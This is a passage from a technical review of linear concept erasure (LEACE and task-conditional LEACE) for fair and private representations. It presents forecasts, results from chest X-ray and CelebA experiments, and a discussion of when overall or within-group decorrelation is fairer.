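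He and colleagues turn this into a forecast that needs only the original embeddings. Let Δ₁ and Δ₀ be the distances between the average scores of positives and negatives within the groups s = 1 and s = 0, in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, each distance is √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), using the AUROC within that group, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Decorrelation then shifts the group s = 1, relative to the other, by

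δ = π₀Δ₀ − π₁Δ₁

The AUROC becomes Φ((Δ₁ + δ)/√2) for positives with s = 1 against negatives with s = 0, and Φ((Δ₀ − δ)/√2) for positives with s = 0 against negatives with s = 1.

If the AUROC for the loans is 0.90 within each group, the formulas give 0.82 for the harder pairs and 0.95 for the easier ones. The harder pairs make up 42% of all pairs and the easier ones only 12%, so the overall AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.90 without the shift. With β = 0.77, as in the chest X-rays, the AUROC for the harder pairs would fall to 0.62.

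The forecast applies only to linear models and assumes that erasure preserves the ranking within each group. It serves a similar purpose to the Gaussian trade-off curve, but for cases where both the task and the attribute are yes-or-no.

### Erasing within task groups

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), an alternative from He and colleagues, removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the part that runs through the task. It projects out the span of two whitened cross-covariances, Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, where LEACE projects out only one, so it removes at most two dimensions. Fitting TC-LEACE requires y and s for the same people, but applying it requires neither, whereas applying the label-specific projections of Eid and colleagues requires a guess at the label.

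After the edit, the remaining covariance is (ρ₁ − ρ₀)·cov(z′, y), which is exactly what the task label implies. When z = y, TC-LEACE changes nothing, whereas ordinary LEACE maps everyone's representation to the same number.

### Treatment history in chest X-rays

The hospital data consist of 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin, New Zealand. A pneumothorax appears in 3,196 of them, a chest tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. So 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of (1 + β)/2 = 0.886.

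He and colleagues computed embeddings with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and fitted the erasers and the attackers on different patients. The conditional AUROC compares patients only with others who have the same diagnosis, and the attacker receives that diagnosis. Except in the row for the linear attacker, the attacker is a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

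| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, conditional, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of the loss that LEACE causes in linear models, with about the same conditional leakage. Models with a nonlinear probe lose little with either eraser, so the choice matters mainly to recipients who train linear models.

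About 73% of LEACE's linear loss came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. The forecast for this part of the loss was 0.146, and the measured value was 0.128. The linear probe detected treated pneumothoraces more easily than untreated ones before erasure, and less easily after LEACE. TC-LEACE also beat LEACE on X-rays without any tube (0.854 against 0.808), so its advantage does not come only from letting the model use the tube as a shortcut.

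After LEACE, the embedding still leaked information beyond what the diagnosis reveals, as the conditional figure of 0.771 shows. A common audit would have missed this because an attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. The same audit would also rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method, because TC-LEACE's overall AUROC includes what an attacker can guess from the diagnosis.

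Subtracting each group's average, as in the residual methods for regression, did worse than no protection, raising a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The loan example shows why. With z = y, subtraction changes the values 1 and 0 into 0.4 and −0.6 in the first group and into 0.7 and −0.3 in the second. The covariance with s is then zero, but each value occurs in only one group and so identifies it.

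Neither version of LEACE stops a nonlinear attacker. In an exploratory test, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. The neural network reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. A hospital with a fixed set of images could fit the erasers this way, so TC-LEACE may have a privacy advantage in that setting that the main experiment doesn't show.

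The study covers only one medical attribute, and He and colleagues had already explored these data before they fixed their hypotheses. Only 170 X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, and TC-LEACE has to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them. This probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better against it. Their test for extra leakage was lenient, since it allowed a rise of up to 0.0785. This matters little for RAD-DINO, where the measured change was −0.004, but TC-LEACE raised the conditional AUROC by 0.025 and 0.023 with two other encoders.

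### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test how the strength of the association affects the results, He and colleagues used CelebA photographs, four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other stood in for the sensitive attribute. After LEACE, linear attackers scored close to chance on new people (AUROC 0.538 to 0.554), while nonlinear attackers averaged 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the encoder. Among photographs with the same task label, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage.

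The forecast worked well here. Its predictions of the loss from comparisons between groups were off by about 0.003 on average, and the loss was 0.011 to 0.014. In the one-third of pairs with the strongest association, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039.

One planned test failed. He and colleagues had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all 85 pairs. The average fell to between 0.004 and 0.007, but after they corrected for running twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above their limit of 0.05. A flaw in the plan also left only 356 of the 1,000 resamples behind these p-values usable.

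| Association between task and attribute | Average size of β | Loss with TC-LEACE, compared with LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, 29 pairs | 0.013 | 0.0003 to 0.0009 larger |
| Medium, 28 pairs | 0.063 | About the same |
| Strong, 28 pairs | 0.226 | 0.020 to 0.022 smaller |

The theory predicts this pattern. When β is near zero, there is almost nothing to preserve, and TC-LEACE removes up to two dimensions while LEACE removes one. The advantage for strong associations is plausible, but He and colleagues report it as a descriptive finding, not the result of a planned test. All their results concern yes-or-no labels, and they offer no nonlinear eraser that works within task labels.

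### Adding shared directions back

*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* analyses what happens as its representation regains m of the directions that predict both y and s. The squared error of the best predictor is then

Δ(m) + noise

where Δ(m) is the error due to the directions left out. Δ(m) never rises as m grows, because a predictor can ignore any direction that doesn't help.

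The paper proves less about fairness. It measures dependence by distance covariance and states that this is zero at m = 0, but perpendicular directions alone don't guarantee that. If y depends only on savings and s only on income, the two directions are perpendicular, yet savings will still correlate with s if people with higher incomes save more. The statement holds for white Gaussian inputs. The paper doesn't prove that dependence rises with every added direction, though it rose in the simulations. As shared directions were added back, the overall error fell, and both the distance between the groups' distributions and the gap between their errors grew. The same happened when the researchers added a nonlinear term that broke the model's assumptions.

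On real data, the method chooses m to minimize the parity gap while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy on validation data.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true-positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 84.9% | 17.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Adult | Chosen m | 76.9% | 3.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Bank | Logistic regression | 91.2% | 6.7 points | 2.6 points |
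| Bank | Chosen m | 89.7% | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

The Adult result is weak. Its accuracy of 76.9% is below the 80.7% needed to meet the 95% threshold, and predicting a low income for everyone is right about 75% of the time. On both datasets, removing shared directions closed much more of the parity gap than of the gap among people with the same label, as expected from a method that decorrelates over the whole population.

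### Choosing between overall and within-group decorrelation

We cannot tell from recorded outcomes which kind of decorrelation is fairer, because different histories can produce the same numbers. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women would do a job well, but recruiters recorded half of the good women as bad. The recorded base rates are then 60% for men and 30% for women. A classifier that accepts all the good candidates and no others satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, its error rates for the two groups add up to 0.3, which equals Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, although it makes no mistakes. It also violates equalized odds, because it accepts 43% of the women recorded as bad and none of the men recorded as bad.

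If the records are correct, the reverse holds, and parity forces real mistakes.

The case for overall decorrelation is therefore strongest when biased people assigned the labels, a concern that *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) also raises. Decorrelation may still be justified when the labels are accurate, since unequal schooling can turn equal talent into unequal skill. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine the rule that parity is right if and only if unjust disparities or measurement errors cause the groups' differences. They find counterexamples and conclude that the origin of the differences is not enough to decide whether parity is right. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) adds the condition that enforcing parity must not harm the disadvantaged group, as it might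 if a bank granted loans that people could not repay.

Overall decorrelation also has the practical advantage of needing no task label, which suits an organization that publishes a representation for uses it cannot foresee. TC-LEACE works for one chosen task, and by design it still allows an attacker who has only the embedding to partly predict s.

Within-group decorrelation makes more sense when the outcome is reliable and the difference is real. Disease rates can differ between populations for physiological reasons, and Jones and colleagues would leave it to a domain expert to judge which differences are fair. Overall decorrelation would make a linear model score patients with the same disease differently depending on their group. In privacy cases like the chest X-rays, it also reduces accuracy to hide information the diagnosis already reveals. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized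 odds becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor improves, which gives a firm that wants to be fair a reason to collect better data.

The law doesn't clearly favour either side. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), demographic parity can uncover both direct and indirect discrimination, but critics object that it cannot separate illegal differences from justifiable ones.

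A designer who distrusts the labels but accepts some differences as legitimate can condition on something other than y. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* describes conditional statistical parity, which requires equal decisions only among people who share some relevant trait, such as an excellent credit history. TC-LEACE would work the same way with credit history in place of y. The designer has to justify that choice, because a credit history can reflect past discrimination, as a label can.
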